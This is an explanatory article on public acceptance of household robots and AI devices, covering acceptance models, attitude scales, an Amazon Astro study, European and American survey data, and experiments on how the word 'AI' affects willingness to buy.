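# Public Acceptance of Robots and AI in the Home

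## What acceptance means and how it is measured

Researchers in psychology, marketing and human-robot interaction study public acceptance of robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in the home. They examine why people welcome, distrust or refuse household machines that sense, decide or move on their own, and how those attitudes affect what people buy and keep using. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, experiments and interviews, so what a result means depends heavily on what the researchers asked and whom they asked.

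An AI-enabled device is a household product, such as a smart speaker, video doorbell or television with a built-in assistant, whose functions depend on machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data. A domestic robot also moves and acts physically in the home with some autonomy. Most domestic robots now in homes are special-purpose robots, which do one task, such as vacuuming or feeding a disabled person. Feeding aids are also one of several kinds of care robot. A humanoid is roughly the size and shape of a person, and its makers intend it for many tasks.

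### Acceptance, adoption, resistance and trust

Acceptance is a person's willingness to have and use a device. Researchers measure it as an attitude or as what people say they would do. Adoption is buying or taking on the device and using it. Resistance is active or passive refusal, which includes not buying a device, switching it off, working around it, abandoning it and protesting against it. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a device or its maker in the expectation that it will behave well. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that earn trust. Researchers usually divide it into ability (the device does its job), benevolence (the device or its maker has the user's interests at heart) and integrity (it follows principles the user can accept).

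People often own a device without being comfortable with it, and smart speakers are the clearest example. Edison Research surveyed 1,190 American smart speaker owners between February and April 2022 for National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (Edison Research, 2022). Sales figures would count all of them as adopters, but 47% said that the device's constant listening bothered them, 52% worried that hackers could use it to reach their home or personal information, and 43% worried that the government could listen to their private conversations. 58% trusted the manufacturers to keep their information secure.

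The same split appears for AI in general. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66% used AI regularly and on purpose and 72% accepted its use, while 54% were wary of trusting it. People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and ethical use, which Gillespie and colleagues think helps explain why so many use tools they distrust but find useful. The survey covered AI at work and in study as well as in private life, so its percentages do not apply to home devices such as smart doorbells or robot vacuums.

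People often accept a technology without adopting it. A person may like the idea of a household robot but never buy one. Some people also nominally adopt a technology they never accepted, as when a software update adds an assistant to a television they already own. The standard models describe this forced deployment poorly because they assume that the consumer chooses.

### Models of intention

The Technology Acceptance Model explains why people adopt or ignore a computer system by two beliefs, which Davis (1989) set out measures for in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort. Ease of use correlated with current use at r = 0.45 in one study and with future use at r = 0.59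 in another, where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relation. Usefulness correlated with use more strongly in both. Davis also found signs that ease of use affects use by contributing to perceived usefulness.

According to ScienceGate's reference entry *Technology Acceptance Model*, Davis measured use by asking people to report their current use and predict their future use. A later test, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, replaced these self-reports with actual use of an e-mail system.

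The model suited offices, where the employer pays for the software. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, adapted a successor to it for people who buy their own devices. The successor was the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), a synthesis of eight earlier theories with four factors. They added enjoyment, price and habit, and named the result UTAUT2. Its seven factors, with a robot vacuum as the example, are these:

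| Factor | Meaning | What a buyer of a robot vacuum might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy (PE) | Expected benefit in doing something | Will my floors be cleaner for less work? |
| Effort expectancy (EE) | Expected ease of use | Can I set it up without help? |
| Social influence (SI) | Belief that family and friends think one should use it | Does my sister keep telling me to get one? |
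| Facilitating conditions (FC) | Resources and support at hand | Is there wifi, and someone to call? |
| Hedonic motivation (HM) | Fun or pleasure in using it | Will I enjoy watching it go round? |
| Price value (PV) | Benefits weighed against cost | Is it worth the money? |
| Habit (HT) | Use that has become automatic | Do I start it every morning without thinking? |

In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

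Intention = w₁PE + w₂EE + w₃SI + w₄FC + w₅HM + w₆PV + w₇HT + error

Researchers estimate each weight w from questionnaire answers. It is the change in predicted intention when its factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A second equation predicts use from intention, habit and facilitating conditions. Venkatesh and colleagues also let the weights vary with age, gender and experience.

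They tested the model on 1,512 mobile internet users in Hong Kong, asking about the factors and intentions first and about use four months later. In a simple version that left out age, gender and experience, habit had the largest weight on intention (0.32), followed by enjoyment (0.23) and expected performance, or usefulness (0.21). Price had a smaller weight (0.14). Enjoyment thus counted slightly more than usefulness, whereas workplace studies usually find the reverse. Fit is usually measured by the share of variance explained, where 100% means that the model reproduces every person's answer and 0% means that it does no better than giving everyone the average. The simple version explained 44% of the variance in intention and 35% in use. Adding age, gender and experience raised these shares to 74% and 52%.

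Intention is easier to predict than use, even in a study designed around both. Habit correlated more closely with later use (0.49) than intention did (0.42), and intention mattered less as people gained experience. These results are hard to apply to home robots because Venkatesh and colleagues excluded people who had never used mobile internet and so had no habit to report, and most people have no habit of using a humanoid robot either.

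UTAUT2 also omits a factor from the original UTAUT, voluntariness, meaning how free a person is to decline. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped it because they reasoned that consumers, unlike employees, act almost entirely by choice. That assumption was reasonable for mobile internet in 2008, but it is much less so for an appliance whose maker adds AI after the sale.

### Resistance as a set of barriers

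A low acceptance score does not show why people resist a product. Ram and Sheth (1989), in *Consumer Resistance to Innovations*, argued that people resist a new product because it disrupts a routine they are happy with or conflicts with their beliefs. They sorted the obstacles into three functional barriers and two psychological ones.

The usage barrier arises when a product fits poorly with existing habits. For example, a robot vacuum is a nuisance in a household that leaves toys on the floor. The value barrier arises when a product offers too little for its price compared with alternatives, such as an ordinary vacuum cleaner. The risk barrier covers physical harm, wasted money, a product that may not work and embarrassment in front of others. Tradition and image are psychological barriers. Tradition concerns customs and family norms, such as the belief that relatives, not machines, should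 look after old people. Image concerns the associations people have with a product's category, maker or country of origin.

Ram and Sheth also ranked resistance by strength. Some people are not drawn to a product, some postpone buying it because it seems too risky, and some are convinced it is unsuitable and campaign against it. All of them would answer "no" if a survey asked whether they would buy a home robot, though a lower price might persuade those who are postponing but not those who are opposed.

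They wanted to help firms sell, so they advised them to tackle the causes of resistance. Their examples included dishwasher makers who sold to home builders, so that the machine was already in the kitchen when the family moved in. Their list of barriers is useful for other purposes too, but it gives no way to tell a mistaken worry from a sound one. An owner who keeps a camera out of the bedroom, for example, may understand the device well and have a sound worry about it.

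### Questionnaires and effect sizes

Researchers compare people's attitudes by adding up their answers to a fixed set of statements. The older of the two main sets for robots is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan and published in 2006. The HRI Scale Database's *Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale* (2024) lists its 14 statements, which cover interaction with robots, robots' influence on society, and robots with emotions. One is "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Dutch and Japanese participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

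NARS scores are somewhat related to how people react to a real robot. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had 28 students and staff at a British university share a mock living room with a robot that brought them a pen. People with higher scores on the statements about actual encounters felt less comfortable close to the robot, though the correlations were moderate, at about 0.45, and the sample was very small. The scale also worked differently in Britain than in Japan. Syrdal and colleagues had to drop three of the 14 statements, including "The word 'robot' means nothing to me," before answers to the rest were consistent with one another. Comparing average scores between countries is therefore risky.

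The newer set is the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS), which Mika Koverola and colleagues published in 2022. It has 20 statements, five each on personal comfort, personal unease, hopes for society and worries about society (HRI Scale Database, *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)*, 2024). For example, "I don't want a robot to touch me" measures personal unease, and "Widespread use of robots is going to take away jobs from people" measures worry about society. Someone can therefore score high on both hope and worry, which a purely negative scale cannot show. But GAToRS mixes two of the concepts defined above, since "I can trust a robot" counts towards personal comfort.

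The quality of such tools is uneven. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) rates more than 50 of them on 13 criteria for development and testing. GAToRS meets all 13, and NARS meets 69%. The paper also cites a review of papers from two leading robotics conferences between 2015 and 2021. Of the 889 papers that used questionnaires, 92% used ones that the researchers had made up or altered without validating them, so two studies that both report "trust in robots" may have measured different things.

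Experiments also need a measure of the difference between groups. Suppose one group reads a description of a vacuum cleaner that includes the word "AI" and another group reads the same description without it. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual ratings. If the averages are 4.5 and 4.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the higher group would give ratings above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

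### A worked example: Amazon's Astro

Astro is a small wheeled robot from Amazon that maps, moves around and monitors a home. In *Astro, I'm Home!*, Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied which beliefs best predict the intention to use it. They kept one in a home for two months, noted the difficulties of using it, and made a video of 2 minutes 43 seconds showing the robot doing its tasks and these difficulties. They recruited 232 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, and 198 gave usable answers.

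The researchers had 14 possible predictors: six of the seven UTAUT2 factors (all but facilitating conditions), usability, trust, the three parts of trustworthiness, first impressions of warmth and competence, and the NARS score. With so many predictors and so few people, an ordinary weighted sum tends to fit accidents of the sample. They therefore used Lasso regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

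average squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

The second term penalizes large weights and pushes the least useful ones to exactly zero. The researchers fitted the model on 70% of the participants and tested it on the remaining 30%, about 60 people.

Usability received the largest weight, 0.15, followed by trust at 0.14, expected performance at 0.13, enjoyment at 0.11 and social influence at 0.09. Price received only 0.04, and effort expectancy, ability, benevolence and warmth fell to zero. The model explained 76% of the variance among the people it was fitted on, but only about 55% among other people. The 74% from Hong Kong may also overstate how well that model would predict acceptance among new people, because Venkatesh and colleagues calculated it on the same people they used to fit the weights.

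The ranking is less firm than it looks. Effort expectancy and usability are nearly the same belief, and when two predictors overlap, Lasso tends to keep one and discard the other, so the zero for effort does not mean that ease is unimportant. The same may be true of ability, which may overlap with trust. Under Ridge regression, a related method that shrinks weights without removing them, price came close behind the leading UTAUT2 factors. Fischer and colleagues report centring their variables but do not mention putting them on a common scale. If they only centred them, trust would matter more than usability, because answers about trust varied more. The video also focused on usability problems, which may have made viewers think more about usability.

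The study's design has other limits. A video cannot convey what it is like to be followed down the hall by a camera on wheels, or show whether people still like the robot after a month. The panel was young (35 on average), nearly two-thirds male and 90% white, and rated its own familiarity with robots at 5.35 out of 7, so it represents the public poorly, and the older people whom many care robots are meant to serve even less well. Participants reported their beliefs and intentions in one sitting, which can exaggerate the link between the two, and the study did not vary the robot's usability or price to test whether intentions changed. Because no one had to pay for an Astro, the low weight on price is weak evidence about buyers. Sales records and long-term studies of use are needed to show whether people who say they would use such a robot go on to buy one and keep using it.

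## What surveys show about attitudes to home robots and AI devices

### Europe since 2012

The longest run of comparable figures comes from Europe, where opinion of robots became less favourable between 2012 and 2017. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), Gnambs and Appel pooled three waves of Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, covering 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers surveyed a new sample in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. They first described a robot as a machine that can help with everyday tasks without constant guidance, with examples including a factory co-worker and a robot cleaner. People then gave their general view of robots and rated the statements that robots benefit society by helping people and that robots are needed for work too hard or dangerous for humans. Gnambs and Appel combined the three answers into a score from 0 (most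 negative) to 9 (most positive).

The average score fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. The total drop was 0.41 points and the standard deviation of individual scores was about 1.93, which gives a small effect (d = −0.41 / 1.93 ≈ −0.21). Gnambs and Appel compare it with experiments designed to change people's attitudes, which produce a d of about 0.22 on average and rarely more than 0.33. European opinion therefore shifted about as much in five years as attitudes do in a typical experiment of this kind, but it was still favourable on balance in 2017.

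Comfort with having a robot assist at work fell from 5.09 to 4.17 on a scale from 0 to 9 (d = −0.30). Only 0.09 points of that drop came before December 2014, and the other 0.83 came after. But comfort with surgery by a robot rose from 2.90 to 3.19, and comfort with driverless cars rose from 2.71 in 2014 to 2.87 in 2017. Comfort with robots that look after elderly and infirm people, the closest item to home life, fell from 3.44 to 3.34. Gnambs and Appel suspect that news coverage of automation caused the later drop in comfort with robots at work, but they had no data on coverage to test this.

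Part of the decline may come from a change in the questionnaire's wording. In 2014 the Commission asked about robots alone, and 72% of Europeans agreed that robots are good for society, according to euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC* (2015). In 2017 at least some statements paired robots with AI. *General attitudes toward AI*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, quotes one of them: "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." The trade publication Innovators Magazine reported that 68% in that wave called robots and AI good for society. Gnambs and Appel do not discuss a change of wording.

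GovAI's researchers tested whether it matters if a survey names AI or robots. They showed Americans a statement that the technology needs careful management, in one of three versions naming AI, robots or both. About 82% agreed overall, with no detectable difference between versions. This is only weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter in other surveys. Almost everyone accepted the statement, so the wording could have had little effect, and wanting a technology managed carefully is different from liking it.

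Nearly half of the decline came before the 2017 questionnaire. The general score fell by 0.41 points in total, 0.19 of them by December 2014. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) puts the share with a positive view at 70% in 2012 and 64% in 2014. It is less certain that the rest of the fall reflects a real change in attitudes. Gnambs and Appel checked that the three answers were related to one another in much the same way in each wave, but that check could miss a change that lowered all three equally. However, if the words "artificial intelligence" had made people more negative in general, comfort with robot surgery and driverless cars would probably have fallen too.

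General approval of robots is a poor guide to whether people want one at home. In the 2014 wave, 72% thought robots were good for society, but only 20% would consider having one in the house, according to euRobotics.

More recent European figures are mixed. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on interviews in April and May 2024, found that 62% of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace. It lists this as one point higher than in 2017, so the fall in opinion of robots at work seems to have stopped. But views of "the most recent digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence" had worsened. The share who thought them good for society fell in 26 of 27 countries, and the share who thought them good for their own quality of life fell by five points to 62%.

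The same interviewers asked people whether they had the skills to use such technology in daily life, giving smart appliances for heating, cooking and cleaning as examples. Seven in ten thought they did. The share was 85% among people aged 15 to 24 and 55% among those aged 55 and over. Many of the intended users of care robots therefore doubt that they could use one.

### Differences between people and between countries

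Men scored higher than women on Gnambs and Appel's general scale (d = 0.21), a difference as large as the whole five-year decline. Three more years of education were associated with a score 0.19 higher. White-collar workers were slightly more positive than blue-collar workers (0.08) and people without a job (0.07). Age made almost no difference to the general score, but comfort with robots that care for the elderly and infirm fell by 0.18 points with each decade of age. By that estimate, a 75-year-old would be about 0.7 points less comfortable than an otherwise similar 35-year-old. A European Commission study of social robots in healthcare also found that men were more positive than women and that older people were slightly more concerned.

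Danes' attitudes to robots averaged 6.80 in 2017 and Greeks' averaged 4.95, a gap of nearly one standard deviation of individual scores. But most countries' averages were close to the middle, so differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variance in individual scores. The country averages had a variance of about 0.18 (a standard deviation of 0.43), compared with about 3.84 for individual scores (a standard deviation of 1.96). Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of a person's attitude to robots.

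The score also fell considerably in the countries where robots had been most popular, with a d of 0.41 in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark. It hardly changed in Italy or Portugal. *Robot Acceptance at Work* (2019), a separate analysis of the first two waves, likewise found that individual traits explained acceptance of robots at work better than national traits did. Among the national traits, a country's orientation towards technology mattered more than the share of its jobs at risk from automation. Both papers use the same survey, so their findings do not independently confirm each other.

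### Devices and doubts in American homes

The best current figures on AI-enabled devices come from the United States. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from the randomly recruited panel of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They found that 35% had a smart speaker, 18% a doorbell with AI features, 13% a robot vacuum with AI and 11% a thermostat with AI. For the last three, they first asked whether people had a doorbell, vacuum or thermostat at all, then explained what AI does in some of them, naming brands such as Ring and Roomba, and asked whether theirs was one. Without that explanation, many owners might not have known that their device used AI. When GovAI's researchers asked Americans some years earlier which products use AI, only 55% picked smart speakers.

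Opinion of AI in the same survey was more negative than positive. Of the respondents, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, 16% expected it to be good, and 31% thought the good and bad would balance. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives (31% negative, 23% positive). Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to make it more secure.

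Young Americans use chatbots more than older people do, but this has evidently not made them optimistic about AI. Two-thirds of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 48% expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of the older group, a gap that exists partly because older people were more often unsure. The shares who expected a benefit were almost identical, at 14% and 15%. Young adults were also less likely to have an AI-enabled robot vacuum, at 9%, compared with 15% of people aged 30 to 49 and 12% of people over 65. That probably has more to do with money and housing than with opinion.

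In upper-income families, 23% had a robot vacuum with AI and 22% had a thermostat, compared with 7% for each in lower-income families. Richer people were also more hopeful about what AI would do for them, so the income gap does not show whether money or attitude matters more. Women were much more negative about AI than men, yet they were about as likely to have each of the four home devices. This is not evidence that attitudes are irrelevant to buying, because a household shares its doorbell or thermostat, and a woman who dislikes AI may live with a man who bought one.

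People who expect AI to do harm may not be thinking of home devices. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first kind of AI they thought of, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction and 2% virtual assistants. Answers about "AI" are therefore mostly about something other than home devices such as robot vacuum cleaners, so researchers interested in those devices have to ask about them specifically.

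### Why people hesitate over a household robot

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,247 American adults online about household robots on 30 and 31 January 2025, a few weeks after manufacturers showed prototypes at the CES electronics fair in Las Vegas. It found that 38% were interested in having a robot to help with household tasks. Interest was higher among men (43%) than women (33%), and it fell from 52% among people aged 18 to 34 to 26% among those aged 55 and over.

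Cleaning floors was the most popular job for a robot in YouGov's survey, at 93%, followed by dishes (87%), laundry (86%) and organising the home (86%). Help with caring for children or elderly relatives came last at 55%. YouGov does not state who answered this question, but the figures probably describe people who were already interested in a household robot, since only 38% of adults want one.

YouGov also asked what worried people about household robots:

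| Concern | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Cost | 60% |
| Reliability and performance | 49% |
| Privacy and data security | 48% |
| Safety of family members | 43% |
| Space in the home | 33% |
| Job losses | 21% |

Most of these are obstacles that Ram and Sheth described in 1989. Cost is their value barrier and lack of space their usage barrier. Reliability, privacy and safety are all risks, but they call for different remedies. A robot that drops plates needs better engineering, and its owner may accept it once it does the task well. A robot with a camera can work perfectly and still send pictures of the bedroom to its maker. Safety depends on a robot's weight, strength and shape, which hardly matter for a smart speaker.

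Job losses are the least common concern on the list, though a sizeable minority, one in five, still cite them. This is the only listed concern that is more about other people than the buyer, so someone can want a cleaning robot and still object to its effect on cleaners' jobs.

YouGov's list leaves out two further sources of resistance, the word "AI" itself and unwanted features added to products people already own. The second omission is natural in a poll about a purchase, which people can decline to make. The ranking covers only the reasons YouGov offered, so these features could not have appeared in it however much people resented them.

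Few respondents expected to face the decision soon, so it was easy for them to express interest. Only 7% thought household robots would be common within two years and 15% said three to five years, while 24% expected it to take more than a decade and one in ten said never.

### Rooms, roles and countries

The most recent comparison of Europe with East Asia is a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. Hexagon, which makes measurement and automation technology for factories, commissioned it. According to Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 46% in the home and 39% in classrooms.

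Preferences also differed sharply by task. In Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% of adults would rather have a robot than a human lift and move heavy things, and 50% would choose a robot to clean shared spaces. Only 12% would choose a robot to care for the sick, the elderly or children, while 71% wanted a human. The survey covered workplace tasks, so the cleaning result is only indirect evidence about homes.

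Comfort with a robot in the home ranged from 32% in Britain to 63% in China. The share of adults worried that something might go wrong was 52% in Britain, 45% in the United States and Brazil, 44% in Germany and China, 42% in India, 39% in Switzerland, 35% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Adults in Japan and South Korea were less worried than those in the European countries, while adults in China were about as worried as Europeans.

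Hexagon attributes these differences to exposure, arguing that people fear robots most where they seldom see them. Britain fits this explanation, since its adults were the least likely to have seen or used a robot (30%) and the most worried. China does not fit well. Three-quarters of Chinese adults had seen or used a robot, while Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports a figure of 38% for Germans, yet the two countries were equally worried. Chinese adults were also the most excited about robots, at 81%, so they seem to combine strong hopes with average fears. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of exposure from other differences between countries such as Britain and South Korea. Comparing individuals is a better way to study whether meeting a robot changes a person's mind.

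Hexagon, the survey's sponsor, sells to industry, and that interest is more evident in its interpretation of the results than in the numbers. Its chief technology officer concluded that "the path to adoption runs through industry, not around it." The same answers would also support the simpler conclusion that people accept robots where they do not have to live with them.

Surveys give mixed support to the popular belief that the Japanese love robots. Japan was among the least worried countries in Hexagon's figures. However, *Nearly half of German users consider household robots part of the family*, by the management consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports that 63–66% of American respondents felt a strong emotional connection to their household robots, compared with 28–38% in China and Japan. This study also has a commercial purpose, which is to advise manufacturers on customer loyalty, and it covers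 people who use household robots rather than the public. The two findings are compatible, since people can worry little about robots without feeling attached to them. Gnambs and Appel's 2019 review of earlier comparisons found no conclusive evidence that Asian societies are especially fond of robots.

The word "robot" may mean different things in different countries. Hexagon's interviewers used a broad definition that included machines that build products, deliver goods or help at home, yet 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults said they considered AI chatbots to be robots. Some of the Chinese enthusiasm for robots may therefore be enthusiasm for chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited about AI in general, so this worry is not limited to Britain and the United States.

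### How the question changes the answer

In June 2018 Brookings, a research institute in Washington, polled 2,021 American internet users, and 61% said they were uncomfortable with robots. Journalists have since applied the figure to robots in the home. Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants*, for instance, reported it as discomfort with robots "in their homes." The question was "How comfortable are you with robots?", so people may have been thinking of a factory arm, a drone or a robot in a film.

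In the same poll, 61% also described themselves as unworried about robots, and only 17% as worried. (The article's text gives 29%, which contradicts its own table of answers.) So discomfort in this poll cannot have meant fear for most people. It may have meant no more than unfamiliarity. Questions about a robot in general, about a robot for a task and about a robot in a room produce quite different impressions of the public:

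| What people were asked about | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with "robots" | Brookings, US, 2018 | 16% comfortable, 61% uncomfortable |
| A robot that helps clean the home | Brookings, US, 2018 | 20% interested, 68% not |
| A robot that helps care for a child or aging relative | Brookings, US, 2018 | 9% interested, 84% not |
| A robot to help with household tasks | YouGov, US, 2025 | 38% interested |
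| Comfort with robots in the home | Hexagon, nine countries, 2025 | 46% comfortable |

Some of the rise from 20% to 38% over seven years may reflect growing interest, but the two polls are hard to compare. Brookings asked about cleaning, while YouGov asked about household tasks in general, which gives people more reasons to say yes. The polls also drew on different online samples.

Survey answers about care are especially sensitive to how the question is framed. When Hexagon asked people to choose between a human and a robot, hardly anyone chose the robot. Researchers at two universities instead asked nearly 5,000 people about their willingness to use robots in home care, and most were cautiously open to it, according to University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* (2025). Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among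 users* says the respondents were older adults, their families, care staff and robot developers, not the general public, and developers have an obvious reason to approve. The two results are compatible, since a daughter who would never let a robot replace her father's carer may be glad of one that helps the carer lift him. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist whom Hexagon quotes, similarly says that most people refuse to be "cared for by a robot" but want technology that keeps them independent at home for longer.

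When pollsters ask about "a robot" without showing one, each person has to imagine it. Gnambs and Appel note that most people imagine something human-like, although most of the robots people own are not. A person who has a robot vacuum may therefore report discomfort with robots while thinking of one from a film. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Astro by showing everyone the same video. However, neither their study nor any of these polls compared people who were shown a robot with people who were not, so the results cannot show how much difference seeing one makes.

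Brookings and YouGov both asked what people would pay for a household robot, but they offered different price bands. Brookings' bands began at $1 to $250 and ended at "over $1,000," and only 3% chose the top band. YouGov's began at less than $500 and went past $5,000, and 24% chose $1,001 to $5,000. Inflation and better robots may account for part of the difference. But most people have never priced a household robot, so the bands influence their idea of what one should cost, and some would probably have named a lower figure if YouGov had used Brookings' list. Willingness to pay also rose with income. In YouGov's poll, 14% of people earning under $40,000 would pay between $1,001 and $5,000, compared with 38% of those earning over $80,000. YouGov measured interest without mentioning a price, so the share who were interested includes people who would want a robot only at a price that no maker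 may ever offer.

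## How the word "AI" changes what people will buy

Calling a product "AI" can make people less willing to buy it, even when nothing else about the product changes. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published six experiments on this in 2024. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one in which people read the same description of a smart television, except that one group's version included the term "artificial intelligence." Products described as using AI were consistently less popular across the experiments.

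Some of the comparisons were between "AI" and another label. *Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?* (Rogelberg, 2024), an article in Fortune, reports that about 200 participants saw products labelled either "AI-powered" or "high tech." The products ranged from televisions and vacuum cleaners to health services, and Gursoy said that intention to buy fell "in every single case." But "high tech" is itself a selling phrase, and if it makes a vacuum cleaner more attractive, "AI-powered" could score lower without putting anyone off. The television experiment is better evidence that the word "AI" puts buyers off, because the other group read no substitute for it.

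Cicek and colleagues attribute the drop to emotional trust, meaning how safe and comfortable people feel about relying on a product, as opposed to their judgement of whether it works. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the word into two steps:

Effect through trust = a × b

Here a is the change in emotional trust caused by the word "AI", and b is the change in intention to buy associated with one more point of trust. The evidence for a is good because the researchers decided which description each person read. The evidence for b is weaker because they did not set how much trust each person felt, and someone who already wants a new television may report more trust in it for that reason.

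The effect was larger for products that people considered risky, such as cars. In the researchers' model, the word "AI" lowers trust in risky products more than in safe ones. The word may make people unsure what the machine will do, which matters more for a car that might brake too late than for a television that might recommend a dull film. Cicek advised firms to describe features and benefits and to avoid AI buzzwords.

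### How large the effect is

The six experiments agree on the direction of the effect, but this does not show that it is large. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. The average effect was small (d = −0.21). That average covers judgements such as competence and performance as well as willingness to buy.

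Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion had shrunk over time, to close to zero in the most recent years, and that it was smaller in experiments that resembled real life more closely. Reading a description of a television is very different from shopping for one, so the label probably reduces sales by less than Cicek's results suggest. The decline over time is less relevant to those results, because it was clearest for what Zehnle and colleagues call cognitive responses, such as whether AI is competent, whereas Cicek's explanation concerns feelings.

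*Not all AI is created equal*, an account of the research by Valenzuela's university, Esade, reports that labels emphasising a physical body, such as "robot", drew much more negative responses than any other. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, reports instead that people were more favourable to tangible robots than to intangible algorithms. It compares AI with human beings, and finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and see no need for individual treatment. Otherwise they avoid it (d = −0.50). The two analyses compare different things, which may explain part of their disagreement about robots, but the disagreement is too large to dismiss. A maker could not safely conclude from either that "robot" is a better or worse word to put on a box.

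A third synthesis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), covered 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. It found that acceptance depended on an AI's capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise and how human it seemed. A shopper can learn almost nothing about the first three from the word "AI" alone.

### When the label helps

The word can also raise expectations. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a pointing experiment in which people expected more from a system labelled "AI-assisted." They performed no better with it, and they rated its usability and the effort it took no differently. This is compatible with Cicek, because expecting a product to perform well is different from trusting it emotionally. A shopper may expect an AI vacuum cleaner to be clever and still feel uneasy about owning it. The higher expectations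 also create a problem for the maker, whose product has to meet them.

AI has an advantage where people value a machine's indifference. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people judged products from companies that used either an AI or a human to enforce moral rules. Intention to buy averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human (d = 0.42) for products with little moral risk, and 4.86 and 4.48 for products with more. However, the companies used the AI in their own operations, and it was not something the customer would take home.

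A more specific label can also help. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some advertisements carried a label, modelled on Europe's Nutri-Score food label, that used traffic-light colours to grade how well the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Higher grades raised trust, intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth, but did not change their opinion of the brand. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling grade. A good grade would therefore help a maker, but a maker whose product would get a poor grade would do better to leave the label off unless the law required it. All the products used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether a top grade would make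 up for the loss that Cicek found.

For a firm that uses AI, leaving the word out of its marketing is safer than denying that it uses AI. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment with about 400 people that varied whether a firm said it used AI and whether it really did. Participants knew the truth in each case. They gave an average rating of 2.12 to a firm that used AI but denied it, compared with 3.39 for one that truthfully said it did not use AI (d = 0.97). Falsely claiming to use AI brought no comparable penalty, an odd result for consumer protection because it gives firms little reason not to overstate their use of AI. A firm following Cicek's advice can advertise a vacuum cleaner by how well it avoids furniture, but telling a customer who asks that there is no AI inside would take that advice too far.

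### Five reasons for aversion

Emotional trust could fall for several reasons. In *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, De Freitas and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and grouped the sources of resistance into five categories: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. Their review covers tools from robots and self-driving cars to virtual assistants, according to the University of Melbourne's *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*. All five categories also apply to AI in the home.

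Opacity means that people cannot tell how a machine makes its decisions. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum may have no idea why it skipped the hallway on Tuesday and cleaned it on Wednesday. Emotionlessness is the belief that AI cannot feel and is therefore bad at anything that calls for feeling. A widower might let a voice assistant remind him to eat but find its attempts to console him insulting.

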